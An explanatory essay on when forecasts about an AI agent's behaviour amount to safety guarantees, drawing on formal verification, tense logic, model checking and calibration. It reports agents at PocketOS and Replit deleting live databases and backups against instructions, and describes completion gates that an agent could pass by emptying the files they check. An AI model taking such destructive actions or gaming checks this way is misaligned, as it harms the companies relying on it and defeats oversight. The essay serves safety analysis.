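# When a forecast of an AI model's behaviour can count as a safety guarantee

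## What would make a forecast about an AI model a guarantee?

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that together turn an input into an output. A developer sets the weights by training the model. Most models now in wide use are language models, which take in and produce text. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, so that some of the text it produces is carried out as commands to edit a file, run a program or call an online service. Developers and outside evaluators test models and agents before release, and sometimes prove things about parts of them. They use the results to predict later behaviour, often concluding that "it will behave safely".

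A forecast is a statement made now about what a system will do later, either with certainty or with a probability. A guarantee is a forecast that rules out some outcome, over a stated range of inputs and time, on grounds available before the event. The difference matters because a company that believes it has a guarantee may give the system a password or stop keeping a second copy of its data.

Suppose a coding agent works on a company's servers and must never delete backups. Before release, its developer runs it on 10,000 test tasks, and it deletes no backups. Customers then give it a million tasks. What can the developer justifiably tell them about the risk to their backups?

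The agent is imaginary, but accidents like this have happened. According to Jer Crane, founder of the small software company PocketOS, on April 24, 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that a single call to the cloud provider Railway was enough. The deletion took nine seconds, and an AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours. Crane's account calls for some caution because, as Landymore points out in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, he relied heavily on the agent's own explanation of what went wrong. Landymore adds that Railway later restored the data. Fortune (2025) reported a similar case from a year earlier, in which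 an agent made by the company Replit wiped a live database, with data on more than 1,200 executives, during a declared freeze on changes.

### Five claims about one agent

The developer could make any of five claims about the backup agent. It helps to compare them by the outcome each one excludes, the inputs and period it covers, and the grounds for it that are known beforehand.

| Claim | What it excludes | Inputs and period | Grounds |
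|---|---|---|---|
| It will delete backups or it won't | Nothing | All inputs, for ever | Logic alone |
| It probably won't | No outcome; it calls one unlikely | Usually unstated | Often unstated |
| It didn't in 10,000 tests | Deletion in those runs | The test tasks, in the past | The test record |
| It can't so long as it lacks this permission | Deletion by any route that needs the permission | Every input, until someone grants the permission | The server's access controls |
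| There is a proof that it never will | Deletion in every case that the proof covers | Whatever the proof assumes | The proof, and the evidence for its assumptions |

The claim that it will or it won't is true of every agent, including the one at PocketOS.

"It probably won't" sounds better, but it is weak mostly because it doesn't say what it covers. Suppose the chance of a deletion is one in a million on each task, and the tasks are independent. The chance of at least one deletion in a million tasks is then 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. The claim would be true of the next task but false of the whole period of use, and a customer who hears only "probably" can't tell which the developer meant.

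The test record describes the past, so it becomes a forecast only if we assume that the million later tasks resemble the 10,000 earlier ones. Even then, we need statistics to work out how strong a forecast a clean record supports.

By withholding a permission, a developer can rule out an action without predicting the model's behaviour, because the server rejects the command whatever the model produces. An instruction is another input to the model, so its effect depends on how the model responds. PocketOS had instructed its agent not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them, but the agent ran one anyway, according to Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. PocketOS had not withheld the permission. The agent had found an access token (a string of characters that works like a password)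 with "blanket authority", and by Crane's account no one at the company knew that the token existed. Any claim based on permissions is limited in this way, since it covers only the routes that somebody has thought to close.

A proof can in principle cover every route to harm, but it holds only for the system as the proof describes it. The command that wiped PocketOS deleted a storage volume, and the storage service deleted the volume's backups with it. If the description wrongly had the backups surviving, a proof with no logical errors would still show that the command was safe.

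### The model and the system around it

Studying a model's weights can't reveal a withheld permission, because the permission belongs to the system in which the weights run, along with the tools, tokens, instructions and storage. It therefore matters whether a safety claim is about the weights or the whole system, and developers do distinguish the two. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025), which describes the tests and safeguards for a coding model, separates model-level measures, such as safety training, from product-level ones. Its contents list puts the agent's sandbox (a closed-off space in which it runs) and network access under the product, and training to avoid "data-destructive actions" under the model. The card for the next version, GPT-5.3-Codex, makes the same division and again lists destructive actions under model training.

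An earlier design shows how an agent's surroundings can limit what it does. When OpenAI introduced its Codex agent in May 2025, each agent ran in its own cloud container with no internet access, according to the *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025). Such an agent might well produce a command to wipe a remote database, but it would have no connection over which to send it.

Crane blamed the model less than the systems around it. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, he complained that Railway let one call wipe a volume without confirmation, that the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and that tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach the real environment from the test one. Changing any of these might have saved the backups, even with the same model weights.

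Taken literally, "this model does not delete backups" covers every combination of tools and access tokens that any customer may ever connect to the model. "This installation cannot delete backups" is a much narrower claim and easier to support. It still holds if someone replaces the model and keeps the same permissions, but it lapses once someone adds an access token.

### What counts as deleting a backup?

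Even the narrow claim needs a specification, an exact statement of which behaviours are acceptable. "Never delete backups" is too vague because it leaves unclear whether the agent may overwrite a backup with an empty file or shorten the period for which the server keeps old copies. A rule against commands aimed at backups would have allowed the PocketOS command, which deleted a storage volume and the backups with it. A rule that every existing backup must remain restorable would have prohibited that command, though even this wording leaves some doubt, since Railway did recover the data.

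In *Predictable artificial intelligence* (January 2026), Zhou, Casares and colleagues make the usual engineering distinction between verification, which checks a system against its specification, and validation, which checks it against its intended purpose. A system can pass verification and fail validation when the specification doesn't capture what people wanted. They observe that general-purpose AI models have no specification to verify against. The backup rule is a favourable case, and a rule such as "be helpful" would be much harder to specify.

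Specifications also differ in what evidence could show that a system has broken them. The standard account comes from Alpern and Schneider's *Defining Liveness* (1985), which treats one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeated for ever if the program stops. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if every sequence it can produce is in the set. Their *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (1986) calls these sequences histories. For an agent already at work, a history is one complete way the future could unfold from the present.

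A safety property requires that something never happens. Write P for the property, σ for a history and σᵢ for its first i states. P is a safety property if the following holds for every σ:

if σ is not in P, then there is some i such that σᵢ followed by any continuation is not in P.

If a safety property is violated, the violation happens at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can undo it. "The agent never deletes a backup" is a safety property, because a single deletion recorded in the server log makes it permanently false.

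A liveness property requires that something eventually happens. Formally, every finite history can be continued in at least one way that satisfies the property. An example is "The agent eventually makes every backup that a customer requests." It can't be refuted from a log, however long, because a missing backup may still be made later. Adding a deadline, for example one hour, turns the requirement into a safety property, because a log can show that the hour passed without a backup.

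Satisfying a safety property, in this technical sense, does not make an agent harmless. An agent that does nothing satisfies the rule against deletion, but it would harm a company that relied on it for new backups. A useful specification therefore tends to combine safety and liveness properties, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of one of each. For example, a company might require that the agent keep the old backup until it has verified a new one, which is a safety property, and that it eventually verify a new one, which is a liveness property.

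Safety and liveness properties also require different proof methods. Proving a safety property means finding an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Proving a liveness property means finding a quantity that shrinks as the program runs and cannot shrink forever.

The only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property is the set of all histories, which corresponds to a forecast that is always true, such as "it will delete backups or it won't". Any violation of a safety property becomes irreparable at some finite point, but liveness means that no finite point is beyond repair, so no history can violate a property that is both.

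A guarantee also requires a verifier, which is a procedure for checking the system against the specification. A sound verifier never approves an unsafe system, and a complete one approves every safe system. Suppose a verifier approves an agent only if none of the agent's tokens can change anything in the backup store. If the list of tokens includes every token the agent holds and the access controls work, this verifier is sound. It is not complete, because it also rejects an agent that holds such a token but would never use it to delete anything. A cruder verifier that searches the agent's commands for the word "delete" is neither sound nor complete, because it approves an agent that overwrites backups and rejects one that deletes only temporary files.

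A guarantee requires a sound verifier, because an agent approved by an unsound one could still carry out a deletion. An incomplete verifier rejects some agents that would have done no harm, so the company goes without them. Either standard is trivial to meet alone, since a verifier that rejects every agent is sound and one that approves every agent is complete.

### Valid on average, always, or where predicted

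Customers want an agent that does useful work, and most of that work has no sound verifier. Zhou and colleagues argue that predictable validity is a better option than proof or averages. By "validity" they mean any outcome that people care about, such as success or safety. A system is probably valid if it is valid on average, provably valid if it is proven valid for all inputs, and predictably valid if someone can say in advance, precisely and reliably, on which inputs it will be valid.

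Their illustration has six self-driving cars, each with an expected validity of 62.5%. One car's failures depend almost entirely on how winding the road is, another's on fog, and two more cars' on both. The last two cars' failures follow no simple pattern in these features. All six perform equally well on average, but a passenger with a map and a weather report can judge when to use the first car and has little basis for judging when to use the last.

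They favour predictable validity because they think that, for many AI systems and especially general-purpose ones, full verification is no longer feasible and averages are no longer sufficient. The passenger cannot tell from an average whether tonight's journey will be safe, and a human driver cannot tell from it when to take the wheel. Validity is also easier to predict than behaviour, they add, since one can forecast a safe arrival without forecasting every turn. They would even accept a weaker system if its failures were easier to foresee. In a competition on navigation tasks, the agent Sparklemotion was more accurate than the agent Juohmaru but much less predictable, and they suggest that Juohmaru could be preferable.

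In practice, the method needs a second model, called an assessor. Before the first model runs, the assessor uses the features of a task to estimate the probability of a valid outcome, which it learns to do from test records. The result is a validity envelope, which is the largest set of conditions in which expected validity stays above one chosen level and the assessor's prediction error stays below another. For the backup agent, an assessor might predict risky commands mostly in tasks with expired passwords or full disks. The company could then give those tasks to a person.

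In one experiment that Zhou and colleagues describe, an assessor screened data-formatting tasks for four versions of the language model GPT-3 and rejected those with an estimated chance of success below 1%. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. The share of correct answers among the accepted tasks rose from 55.2% to 69.2%. That is a good result for saving money on hopeless queries, but it would be poor protection for backups, since more than half of the failures got through. The models are old and better assessors exist, but a rare disaster is harder to learn to predict from test records than a common formatting error, and Zhou and colleagues caution that modelling rare events takes more than extrapolating an average.

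Predictability is not valuable by itself either, since a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. The paper acknowledges this and aims to raise validity and predictability together. The envelope still depends on expected validity, which is an average over a better-chosen region, so an envelope with a floor of 99.99% would allow a hundred deletions in a million tasks. Predictable validity greatly improves the answer to the question about scope, one of the three questions, but it does not rule out a deletion on any particular task.

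In theory, it also may not be possible to establish the grounds for a guarantee beforehand. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, ask whether anyone can predict how many mistakes a language model will make when it answers a request it ought to refuse. They count a mistake wherever the answer departs from the safest response the model could give. In their framework, the best possible bound on the number of mistakes equals Littlestone's dimension, a quantity from learning theory. Earlier mathematical work shows that no efficient algorithm can approximate this quantity to within a constant factor, given a standard assumption about hard computing problems. They conclude that such a model's safety can be unpredictable for both attackers and users.

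The argument covers only a worst-case bound over a whole class of responses, which is narrower than its conclusion suggests. An assessor can be accurate on the tasks that customers send without computing that bound. The result also does not affect a withheld permission, which blocks the command however many mistakes the model makes.

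## When does a certain prediction say nothing?

The forecast "The agent will delete a backup or it won't" is certain to be true, but it is useless to a customer because it allows for both outcomes. Forecasts that look far more informative can be just as empty, including some that come with a proof. A small model shows where the certainty comes from.

Suppose customers are about to send the agent its million tasks, and only two histories are possible. In h₁ the agent completes every task and deletes nothing. In h₂ it deletes a backup. Both histories share the same past, including the 10,000 clean tests, and separate only once the work begins. Let S be the forecast "it will be safe", meaning the agent will finish the million tasks without deleting a backup. Let U be the forecast "it will be unsafe", meaning it will delete at least one.

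A statement is settled if it is true in every history still open. Logicians write □S for "S is settled".

| Forecast | In h₁ | In h₂ | Settled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | True | False | No |
| U | False | True | No |
| S or U | True | True | Yes |

So □(S or U) holds while □S and □U both fail. □(S or U) follows from either □S or □U, but it doesn't imply that either holds. It would still hold if we added a million more histories and every one of them ended in a deletion, because it rules none of them out. □S becomes true only when h₂ is no longer open. The developer might close h₂ by withholding a permission. Otherwise the customers must wait until the last task to learn from the log which history they were in.

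### The sea battle

The model is a modern version of a puzzle in chapter 9 of Aristotle's *On Interpretation* about whether there will be a sea battle tomorrow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* explains that Aristotle held it necessary that there either will or won't be a battle, but held that neither outcome is itself necessary. "Necessary" here means necessary given the past and present, which is what the box expresses.

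Aristotle was responding to an argument that one of the two outcomes must already be settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* reconstructs a version from the work of Richard Lavenham, a logician writing around 1380. Applied to the agent, it goes like this:

1. Either the agent will be safe or it will be unsafe.
2. If it will be safe, then it was already true yesterday that it would be safe.
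3. Nobody can change the past, so whatever was true yesterday is now settled.
4. If it is settled that the agent was, yesterday, going to be safe, then it is settled that it will be safe.
5. So if the agent will be safe, its safety is settled.
6. By the same reasoning, if it will be unsafe, that is settled.
7. So either □S or □U.

This conclusion is fatalism. It implies that withholding any permission today could not change the outcome, although the developer can't tell from it which outcome is coming. The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks both histories are really open has to reject a premise. Most of the disagreement is about steps 1 and 3.

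Ju and Grilletti (2018), in *A Dynamic Solution to the Puzzle of Sea Battle*, find the mistake in the reasoning instead. They borrow a view from linguistics on which "if" narrows the range of futures under discussion. Among the futures that contain a battle, a battle is inevitable, so "if there is a battle, it is necessarily so" is true. But the battle is inevitable only within that narrowed range, not across all the open futures, so we can't combine the two conditionals to reach step 7.

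They also distinguish two kinds of necessity. Something is absolutely necessary if it will happen whatever we do, and relatively necessary if, given what we have already ruled out, it will happen whichever remaining option we choose. For example, if the company has decided never to give the agent permission to delete anything, no deletions will happen by that route while the decision stands. This is only relatively necessary, because the company could still change its mind. A developer who calls such a system safe should therefore say which decision its safety depends on.

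### "If it has been verified, it must be safe"

A much simpler mistake can lead to the same false certainty. *'The' Modal Fallacy* (Swartz, 1993) illustrates it with Swartz's brother Paul. If Paul has one daughter and two sons, he has to have at least one son. Paul does have one daughter and two sons, but it doesn't follow that he has to have a son, since he might have had no children. The necessity applies to the whole "if" sentence, but the words "has to" appear in its second half, so they seem to apply only to his having a son.

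The same thing happens with "if the agent's safety is verified, it must be safe". Here V stands for "the forecast S is verified". If only true forecasts count as verified, then □(V → S) holds, where the arrow means "if … then". But from □(V → S) and V we can derive S, not □S. To derive □S we also need □V, which means the verification must itself be settled.

Suppose V means that the forecast turns out to be correct. Then V is true in h₁ and false in h₂. "If V, then S" is true in both histories, so □(V → S) holds, but h₂ is still open, so □S is false. Now suppose V means that the agent passed its 10,000 tests. This V is settled because the tests are over. But h₂ contains the same test record followed by a deletion, so "if V, then S" is false there, and □(V → S) fails. The argument needs both □(V → S) and a settled V, and each reading supplies only one of them, so it seems to work only when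 "verified" changes its meaning partway through.

Swartz points out a similar mistake with probabilities, which is to treat the rate for a group as the chance for each member. Suppose 98% of pneumonia patients recover, but only 23% of those in their eighties and 11% of those with congestive heart failure. Josephine has pneumonia and might belong to both smaller groups, so we can't conclude that her own chance of recovery is 98%. Each figure depends on how we describe her. In the same way, an agent could delete backups on one task in a million overall but on one in a hundred among a rare kind of task, such as work on a full disk. A customer whose disks are always full shouldn't be much reassured by the overall rate.

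### What does "it will be safe" mean?

If two histories are open, is the forecast "it will be safe" true today? Philosophers have given several answers, and three of them are especially useful here. Arthur Prior, who founded the modern logic of tenses in the 1950s, worked out the Peircean and Ockhamist accounts, which he named after the philosophers Charles Sanders Peirce and William of Ockham. Richmond Thomason developed the supervaluationist account. In the two-history model they give these verdicts:

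| Account | "It will be safe" | "It will be safe or it will be unsafe" | "It is settled that it will be safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peircean | False | False | False |
| Ockhamist | True in h₁, false in h₂ | True in both | False |
| Supervaluationist | Neither true nor false | True | False |

On the Peircean account, "it will be safe" is true only if the agent is safe in every open history, so "will" means "must". Since neither outcome is inevitable, "it will be safe" and "it will be unsafe" are both false. The claim that it will be safe or it will be unsafe is also false, because it means □S or □U, and this blocks the fatalist argument at step 1. It is still true that in every open history the agent is either safe or unsafe when the tasks end. Prior preferred this account because he believed in free choice and thought that nothing could make a statement about a free agent's decision true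 before the agent decides.

The main objection to the Peircean account is that people don't use "will" this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who says that it will be sunny in London tomorrow means more than that it might be and less than that it must be, and the Peircean account leaves no room between the two. It also requires a distinction between "it will not be sunny" and "it is not the case that it will be sunny", which few speakers would recognise. And a forecast can come true yet still count as false when it was made. If the developer says today that the agent will be safe, and the agent then completes a million tasks without a deletion, the forecast was still false today on this account, because h₂ was open.

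The Ockhamist account assesses a forecast along one history at a time. "Safe or unsafe" is true along every history, but in Prior's version the question of whether the agent will be safe has no answer until someone specifies a history. Ockham himself believed that one of the open histories will actually happen, and that God knows which. Some later philosophers add this to the model by marking one branch as the actual future, which Nuel Belnap and Mitchell Green call the "thin red line". If the line runs through h₁, "it will be safe" is true now, even though the agent could still delete a backup.

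This account rejects step 3 of the fatalist argument. "It was true yesterday that the agent would be safe" has the grammar of a statement about the past, but its truth depends on what the agent does next week, so it isn't settled in the way that yesterday's log is. Defenders call it a soft fact and the log a hard fact. However, nothing about the server today seems to determine which future the line marks as actual, and if h₁ is already the actual future, it is hard to see in what sense h₂ remains open. Defenders can reply that the line marks what will happen, not what must happen, and nobody has shown their view to be inconsistent. But the line is little help to a developer, because nobody can see which future it marks.

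Thomason's supervaluationist account does not use the line. A forecast is true if it is true in every open history, false if it is false in every one, and otherwise neither. So S and U have no truth value yet, but "S or U" is true. This fits the usual reading of Aristotle, but it oddly allows an "or" statement to be true when neither half is true.

A more serious objection is that the supervaluationist account wrongly equates truth with inevitability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a horse race. Bob has bet on a horse called Frisco, and halfway through the race Rob tells him that Frisco will win. Bob hopes that this is true, but he isn't hoping that it is inevitable. When Frisco does win, Bob says that Rob was right, but on the supervaluationist account what Rob said wasn't true when he said it. John MacFarlane tries to repair this with a relativist account,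 in which a statement's truth depends on when we assess it as well as when someone makes it. Rob's remark was true as judged from the finishing line, but neither true nor false as judged from mid-race.

The last column of the table is the important one for a safety claim. On all three accounts, □S is false while h₂ is open. A developer therefore doesn't need to settle what "will" means and can ask what has closed h₂.

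### Three senses of "verified"

The accounts help separate three things people may mean when they call a forecast "verified". They may mean that it came true, that it is true now although not settled, or that present evidence rules out every unsafe course of events. A guarantee has to rule out an outcome on grounds available before the event, so we can test each claim against that requirement.

Suppose "verified" means that the forecast came true. Bob uses this sense when he says that Rob was right, and we need it to score a forecaster over many forecasts. But nobody can verify S in this sense until the million tasks are over, when the customers have already taken the risk. A lucky guess would also count as verified, because a forecast can come true even if the forecaster had no grounds for it.

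Now suppose it means that the forecast is already true, although not settled. Only an account with an actual future, such as the Ockhamist's, allows this, because Peirceans and supervaluationists don't count an unsettled forecast as true. Even if the Ockhamist is right, the developer gains nothing. Two developers with identical evidence about identical agents could both say "it will be safe", and one could be right and the other wrong, but neither could point to anything in the present to show which.

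Suppose an oracle could report where the red line is. Its report would be useful only if we had reason to believe that it never reports "safe" before a deletion. That belief would itself be present evidence excluding every history in which a deletion follows a report of "safe", so the oracle would give us a guarantee in the remaining sense. If the oracle merely had a good record, it would be a forecaster that we'd have to evaluate.

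In the remaining sense, □S means that present evidence excludes every unsafe history. Let E be the evidence, for example that the server rejects deletion commands and that nobody can change this setting during the period. If E is an established fact about the system, □E holds. If no history in which E is true contains a deletion, □(E → S) holds. Together these give □S, and □ has the same meaning in all three formulas.

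Of the three, only this one gives a guarantee, and the developer needs evidence that S is settled. If the agent and all its customers were completely deterministic, only one history would be open, and either □S or □U would already be true, but the developer still couldn't promise anything without knowing which. The evidence also nearly always includes assumptions about the future, such as that nobody will grant a new permission. If an assumption A isn't itself settled, the developer has established only □(A → S), and advertising □S would repeat the modal fallacy.

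No one can exclude every history with a freak hardware failure, so this standard may seem too demanding. That is a reason to state the assumptions, and often to settle for a probability. A low probability of deletion may be all that a customer needs, but it is a different kind of promise because it still leaves unsafe histories possible.

### Proving "A or B" without proving either

There is a similar gap in mathematical proof. Classical logic allows "A or not A" for any statement A, even when no one can tell which is true. Constructive logic is stricter. To prove "A or B", one must prove A or prove B, and indicate which.

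A well-known puzzle shows the difference. Is there a pair of irrational numbers a and b such that aᵇ is rational? Consider √2 raised to the power √2. If the result is rational, then a = b = √2 is such a pair. If it is irrational, let a be that result and let b be √2. Then aᵇ = (√2^√2)^√2 = √2² = 2, which is rational. So such a pair exists. But this proof doesn't tell us which of the two pairs it is, and a constructive mathematician would want to know. (It is the second, but showing that takes a much harder theorem.)

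A formal theory has the disjunction property if, whenever it proves "A or B", it also proves A or proves B. The standard constructive version of arithmetic has this property, but classical arithmetic doesn't. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 and later refinements show that, if classical arithmetic is consistent, there is a sentence G that it can neither prove nor disprove. It still proves "G or not G", because every statement of that form is an axiom or follows immediately from one. This is the same pattern as in the table of the two histories, with "provable" in place of "settled", except that what is missing is a proof rather than a future event.

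A proof that at least one of two claims is true can be informative but hard to act on if it is non-constructive, meaning that it doesn't show which claim is true. Suppose someone proved in this way that at least one of two releases of the agent never deletes backups. This would rule out that both releases delete backups, but it wouldn't help a company choose which one to install, whereas a constructive proof would identify a release that never deletes them.

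The same holds for a statement about every task. A constructive proof that, on every task, the agent either deletes a backup or doesn't would have to contain a method for determining which it does on each task. If each task runs in a simulated server with a fixed time limit, such a method exists, since one can run the task and check. Computability theory shows that, without the limit, no single method works for all programs. The classical proof is easy because it doesn't require a method.

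### Passing because nothing happened

The prediction that a system will be "safe or unsafe" rules out nothing for any system. A more misleading case is a specification that would rule out a lot in most systems but places no relevant limit on the one being tested. Such a specification is vacuous for that system.

Engineers encountered this problem in model checking, a technique in which a program explores every reachable state of a formal model of a system and reports whether a property holds. If the property fails, the program usually produces a counterexample. If it holds, the engineers may learn very little. Consider the property "every request is eventually granted". A system that never receives a request satisfies it, even if the part that grants requests is broken. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, use a nearly identical example, with acknowledgments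 instead of grants. In the notation of model checking it is

AG(request → AF grant),

where AG means "at every moment of every path" and AF means "on every path, sooner or later".

To detect the problem, an engineer replaces part of the formula and runs the check again. Replacing "AF grant" with "false" gives AG(request → false), which means that no request ever occurs. If the system passes this too, whether it grants requests did not affect the original result. If it fails, requests do occur in the model, so the original pass depended on how the system responds to them.

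Beer and colleagues originally counted a part of a formula as vacuous if replacing it with any other formula leaves the result unchanged. The engineer can check this for "AF grant" with one replacement instead of infinitely many, because "AF grant" appears only once, and in a position where making it harder to satisfy makes the whole property harder to satisfy. "False" is the hardest replacement to satisfy, so if the system passes with "false", it passes with any other replacement. For a part in the opposite position, such as "request" in this formula, the engineer uses "true".

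The quick test fails when the same part appears in several places. An example that Gurfinkel and Chechik discuss is (AX p) or (AX not p), where AX means "in every possible next state". The formula means that either p or its opposite is already settled for the next moment, which is the fatalist's conclusion applied to a single step. This is a substantial claim, and it is false in any system that could go either way. But replacing both occurrences of p with "true", or both with "false", makes the formula trivially true. The quick test would therefore classify every pass as vacuous, even when the result depended on p.

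Gurfinkel and Chechik propose a definition that handles such cases better and gives the same result when someone adds irrelevant labels to the model. In general, the computation needed to apply it can grow exponentially or faster. But for properties that concern all paths rather than the existence of some path, which form a large and useful class, detecting a vacuous pass is no harder than ordinary model checking.

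Vacuous passes are common in practice. As Gurfinkel and Chechik report, Beer and colleagues wrote in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously on the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that such a pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the description of the environment. The figure comes from one laboratory's experience with hardware in the 1990s, so it would be unwise to apply it to AI agents. But even specialists writing formal specifications for machines they understood well got this many vacuous passes at first.

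A vacuous pass can still contain useful information. Suppose the rule is "every deletion follows a human approval", and the agent has no permission to delete anything. The rule passes both before and after the replacement, because no deletion ever occurs. The missing permission protects the backups, but the pass is no evidence that the approval process works. If the company grants the permission next month because "the approval rule passed verification", it will be relying on an approval process that no check has tested.

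### Completion checks that an empty folder can pass

AI agents have made this problem more important, because an agent can itself remove what a check is meant to examine. Many systems run an agent in a loop, in which it works on a task, a separate program checks the result, and the agent tries again if the check fails. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) calls the checking program a gate, and defines a gate as vacuous if it passes when the files that the agent was supposed to produce or repair are absent or empty. An agent could therefore pass such a gate on its first attempt by deleting the files.

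They had shipped such a gate. In one of their loops, an agent had to repair a ledger, and the gate required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions because its debits and credits are both zero and it has no transactions to categorize. The written instructions prohibited deleting rows, but nothing checked whether the agent had done so. The equivalent for the backup agent would be a gate requiring every file in the backup store to open without an error, which an agent that had wiped the store would pass.

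A gate can also make a prediction empty by missing what it is meant to check. Another loop was supposed to catch invented legal citations. Its gate built a search pattern from the abbreviations in a list of known law reports and checked every citation that matched. When Bhardwaj and colleagues gave it an invented case in a series missing from the list, the search found nothing and the document passed. An invented citation is more likely than a real one to name an unknown series, so the gate was more likely to miss invented citations than real ones.

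Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their own catalogue of 69 loops by deliberately damaging correct results and checking whether the gates detected the damage. They found 47 defects in gates that had already passed review. By the paper's own breakdown, two of these cases involved a gate rejecting good work, and eleven involved a gate reporting that it couldn't run when it should have rejected the work, so the 47 defects are not all vacuous gates, although the paper puts them all under that heading.

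After repairs, the gates caught all 209 damaged results in the original test sets, but the researchers had used the same tests to guide the repairs. They then tried a different kind of damage without changing the gates further. The earlier automated edits had blanked a whole file or overwritten it with filler. The new ones kept the file's structure but removed its contents, leaving headings with no text or lists with no entries. The gates accepted 14 of 60 damaged results, or 23.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.4% to 35.4%. Ten of the 14 were vacuous passes, in which a gate passed a collection because it had no items left to check. Three more came from gates that checked for the required headings in a legal or privacy document but not for text beneath them.

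These gates accepted one kind of damaged work 23.3% of the time. That figure isn't the share of gates that are vacuous, or an estimate of how often agents in ordinary use empty a file to pass a check. The researchers wrote the gates, chose the edits and judged the disputed cases. They dropped seven of 21 apparent failures because the edited file still met the stated requirement, which left 14. The contrast between zero and 14 is more persuasive than either number alone because the gates hadn't changed in between.

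A vacuous gate can be fixed by first checking that the right things exist. The ledger gate now has a list of the original transactions and fails if any are missing. A backup gate could record the name of every backup before the agent starts, then require that each one can still be restored.

This wouldn't fix a related defect that Bhardwaj and colleagues call self-attestation, in which the thing under test supplies the answer. In one of their examples, the system required every passing verdict to include a non-empty explanation, but it relied on the explanation's own report of whether it was empty, so a specially built one could return a false answer. A backup gate would have the same weakness if it read the number of deletions from a report written by the agent, so it should read the storage service's own log instead.

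### "Refuses unless the context warrants it"

A claim with an open-ended exception can be nearly as empty as the claim that a model is either safe or unsafe, which vendors have no reason to advertise. For example, "the agent refuses to delete backups unless the context warrants it" means that, for every request, the agent refuses or the context warrants deletion. Does this rule out any behaviour?

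Whether the claim "the agent will refuse to delete a backup unless the context warrants it" rules anything out depends on who decides what the context warrants, and when. If the agent decides, it has presumably judged every deletion it makes to be warranted, so the claim is consistent with whatever it does, including the PocketOS deletion. If reviewers decide afterwards, the claim may rule some behaviour out, but only if they don't shift their standard to fit what the agent did. If a written rule decides beforehand, a log can show that the agent broke it.

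The replacement test from model checking also works here, at least informally. If the claim could still count as true of an agent that never refuses and deletes every backup it is asked to delete, the word "refuses" rules nothing out. The invented phrases below show how other wordings can have the same problem.

| Wording | How it can hold whatever happens | A version that a log could refute |
|---|---|---|
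| Refuses unless the context warrants it | The agent judges the context | Deletes a backup only if a named administrator approved that deletion in the previous hour |
| Deletes only when necessary | Nobody has defined "necessary" | Deletes only backups older than 90 days, and always leaves the three newest |
| Safe under intended use | The developer can call any accident unintended | No deletions on the task types in a list published before release |
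| Avoids destructive actions where possible | A deletion shows that avoidance wasn't possible | Sends no deletion command to the storage service |

A forecaster who always gives the prediction set {safe, unsafe} is certain to be right, because the set includes both possible outcomes, but the forecast gives no information about which one will occur.

A safety claim can still allow exceptions. Companies need to delete old backups, so a rule against all deletion would block necessary work. "The agent leaves the backup alone or an administrator approved the deletion first" is also a disjunction, but a useful one, because it excludes every history with an unapproved deletion. A disjunction is uninformative when its alternatives together cover everything that could happen.

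A claim with real content may still be false. The PocketOS rule prohibited destructive commands that nobody had asked for. It was clear enough that a record of the requests could show a violation, and the agent broke it.

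## What does a good forecasting record prove?

The forecast "The agent has a 1% chance of failing on the next task" allows for both success and failure, so no result on that task can refute it. We can judge such forecasts only by comparing many of them with what happened. But a forecaster can build a good record without knowing which tasks are dangerous, or even anything about the agent, so a good record may not justify trusting the next forecast.

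The most common standard is calibration, which means agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated forecaster gives some tasks a 20% chance of failure, the agent fails on about 20% of them, and likewise for every other probability she states. Checking calibration can expose some bad forecasters. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock on ten-year forecasts made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave 65% to rosy scenarios that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak scenarios that happened 12% of the time.

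To measure calibration, group the tasks by forecast. Let t be the number of tasks, nₚ the number with forecast p, and ρₚ the share of those on which the agent failed. The calibration score is

K = Σ (nₚ/t)(ρₚ − p)²,

where the sum runs over all the forecasts used and 0 is perfect. The Brier score B is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. It splits into two parts:

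B = K + R, with R = Σ (nₚ/t)ρₚ(1 − ρₚ).

R is small when the forecaster sorts tasks into groups on which the agent almost always or almost never fails. Foster and Hart (2023) show the difference with weather that alternates daily between rain and sun. One forecaster correctly alternates between a 100% and a 0% chance of rain, while another says 50% every day. Both have a calibration score of 0, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has 0.25.

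Now take an agent that fails on 1% of its tasks, and four people who forecast its failures.

| Forecasts | Calibration score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% on every task | 0 | 0.0099 |
| 0% on every task | 0.0001 | 0.0100 |
| 20% on a twentieth of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 0 | 0.0080 |
| 100% on every failure, 0% on the rest | 0 | 0 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated, and her Brier score is 0.01 × 0.99² + 0.99 × 0.01² = 0.0099. That score is close to 0 only because failures are rare, and she identifies no dangerous task. The third forecaster is far more useful, because she marks 50,000 of a million tasks at 20%, and a person who reviews those will see all 10,000 failures. Yet her Brier score is only 0.0019 lower than the first forecaster's.

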